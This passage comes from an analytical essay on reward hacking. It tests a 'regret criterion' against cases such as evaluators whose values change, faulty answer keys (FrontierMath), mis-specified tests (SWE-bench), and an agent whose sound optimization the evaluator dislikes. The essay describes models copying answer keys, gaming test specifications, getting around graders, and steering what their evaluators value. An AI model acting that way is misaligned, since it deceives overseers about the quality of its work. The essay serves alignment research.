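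We can't determine from the mathematics alone which of Bob's selves to trust. We can keep his numbers the same but change the story, so that he hates running, a coaching app gets him out of bed every morning, and he comes to love it. Most people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may depend on facts missing from the model of the situation.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Their own proposal is the most cautious, because it permits only policies that every possible version of the person would prefer, or at least not mind, compared with the system doing nothing:

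$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_\theta] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}[U_\theta] \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. In terms of the regret criterion, a reward would be legitimate only if no version of the evaluator would withdraw it. The cost is that the system may never be able to do anything. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone. The rule also gives a vote to any self that the system *could* have produced, so the conspiracy theorist Bob might become could veto a system that would help the actual Bob check facts.

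Another way to fix the test is to ask why the evaluator's verdict changed. If Alice would have relaxed about her diet without the assistant, her later verdict is her own and should stand. If she relaxed because the assistant had learned that contented users score higher, her earlier verdict is the better guide. But this rule would also disqualify a therapy chatbot that did its job, since therapy is meant to change how someone thinks.

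The test needs an exception for changes to the evaluator that their earlier self asked for, or would recognize as correcting a mistake. This exception is close to the modest form of idealization, which corrects only what the evaluator already regards as an error. It works well for Alice, who had said in advance which of her later wishes to ignore, and for a patient who asks for help with harmful thoughts. It gives no answer for people who never considered which changes they would want, probably including most chatbot users.

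### A wrong answer key

A test can reward the wrong answer because the person who wrote it made a mistake. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models keep hacking their rewards, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to the essay, about a third of the official solutions contained an error, so a model that reasoned correctly could never match them. A model trained on those problems could have earned reward only by getting around the grader.

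Epoch AI describes the errors slightly differently. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by the corrected release on June 12, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies a total of 350. These errors were not necessarily wrong answers in the key, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 7% error rate also counted fatally ambiguous questions and faults in the script that checks answers. The share of wrong answers in the key could therefore be well below 42%, but the essay's main point holds because the makers of an unusually careful test had underestimated its errors by a factor of six.

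Suppose that the true answer to a problem is 12 and the key gives 18. One model makes the same slip as the author and answers 18 in good faith. Another finds the key and copies it. A third works out that the answer is 12 and gets nothing. (The essay overlooks the first model, which earns the reward without getting around anything.)

An evaluator who discovered the mistake in the key would withdraw the reward from both models that answered 18. Only the model that copied the key was hacking, unless training on faulty keys had taught the other to make that kind of error. The regret criterion can handle these two cases, but it leaves out the model that correctly answered 12, because there is no reward to withdraw. Yet withholding reward from correct work may do the most damage in training, since it teaches a model that honest reasoning goes unrewarded.

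Software tests can have a similar fault. The essay cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. A model can pass these tests only by guessing or finding out what they require.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately created such a situation by giving models programming problems in which one test expects a wrong output. The model gets three attempts, learns after each one what every test expected, and can decline to submit anything. The researchers count passing every test, including the wrong one, as gaming the specification. A model is unlikely to do this in good faith, because its program has to be right everywhere else and wrong in that one place. Still, someone might read the test as part of the specification. Real software often includes odd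 special cases that a customer insists on, and a programmer who built one in would not be cheating.

The best repair is to treat the answer key or test as only a proxy for what the evaluator wants. A developer who finds a mistake in it should correct it and rescore all the work, raising marks as well as lowering them. To decide whether an answer was a hack, the developer would also need to know whether the model had noticed the mistake and what it thought the test was for. A model that points out a faulty test has answered both questions, which is a good reason to give models a way to report faults and not to penalize them for doing so.

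The regret criterion depends on somebody eventually noticing the evaluators' mistake. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute about an answer. But if evaluators hold a bad standard that no proof can correct, the criterion will confirm their mistakes.

### A sound solution that the evaluator dislikes

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a program that adds up a shop's sales every time someone opens a report. The manager expects a faster way of adding. Instead, the agent changes the program to update a running total with each sale and show that number in the report, which now opens instantly. The manager gives full marks for the speed, but then reads the code, feels that the agent has dodged the task, and lowers the score.

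The test gives no clear verdict when all three conditions of the regret criterion seem to hold but the solution may be better than the one the manager had in mind. According to METR, it often takes specific expertise to tell whether a high score comes from a clever optimization or a brittle hack, and this will get harder as models improve.

A defender of the criterion could require the manager to name a fault and then check whether it exists. Someone can enter new sales, cancel one, correct an entry from last month, and see whether the total is still right. If it is, the manager has learned only that the method is unfamiliar, which is no more relevant than a rater's dislike of long sentences. If the total is wrong after a correction, withdrawing the reward is justified. This kind of check would also expose o3's program for the graphics chip. Without a scorer's answer to copy, the program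 has to do the calculation itself and no longer runs in almost no time.

Checks like these won't find every fault. The manager may reasonably worry that nobody else will understand the code in a year, which is hard to test today. An expert's unease can also indicate a problem that the expert can't yet describe, as it did for some of GPT-4o's testers. It would make sense to suspend the reward in such a case and have another expert review the work without knowing the first one's opinion.

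A related problem comes up in the comments on *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. The essay suggests that something like desperation leads models to cheat when they are stuck. One reader objects that an intelligent agent should try unusual methods on a problem that ordinary methods can't solve. Another replies that this is true only if the problem is important enough, and that it is often better to stop and ask. A further comment distinguishes desperation from thinking outside the box partly by whether the person would later endorse what they did. This is also a regret test, but it depends on the regret of the person who acted rather than the evaluator's.

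The agent could have avoided the manager's dilemma by describing the running total before building it. The manager could then have objected, or explained that clerks often correct old entries. The drawback of seeking approval in advance is that people turn down good ideas they don't yet understand. A trial on a copy of the data would reduce that risk and take little work.

The table lists the verdict that the criterion gives in each case without any repair, and the choice that would settle it.

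| Case | Verdict without repair | Choice that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to read answers that don't exist | no hack, since it earned nothing | whether to count reward that the attempt would have earned |
| A model breaks a rule it may have forgotten | withdraw the reward, but hacking is unclear | what evidence is enough to show that the model breaks the rule because it pays |
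| A person still likes flattery after learning about it | legitimate | whether the rating was for comfort or for advice |
| Users approve of a chatbot and its developer doesn't | depends on the evaluator | who the evaluator is, and what the reward is for |
| A model sends the rating link mainly to friendly customers | every rating is legitimate | whether to judge single ratings or the average |
| A system changes what its evaluator values | legitimate, because the later self approves | which changes of mind the earlier self would accept |
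| An answer matches a mistake in the key | withdraw the reward, but hacking is unclear | whether the standard is the key or the truth, and whether good faith is an excuse |
| An evaluator dislikes a sound solution | withdraw the reward | whether the evaluator must name a fault that others can confirm |
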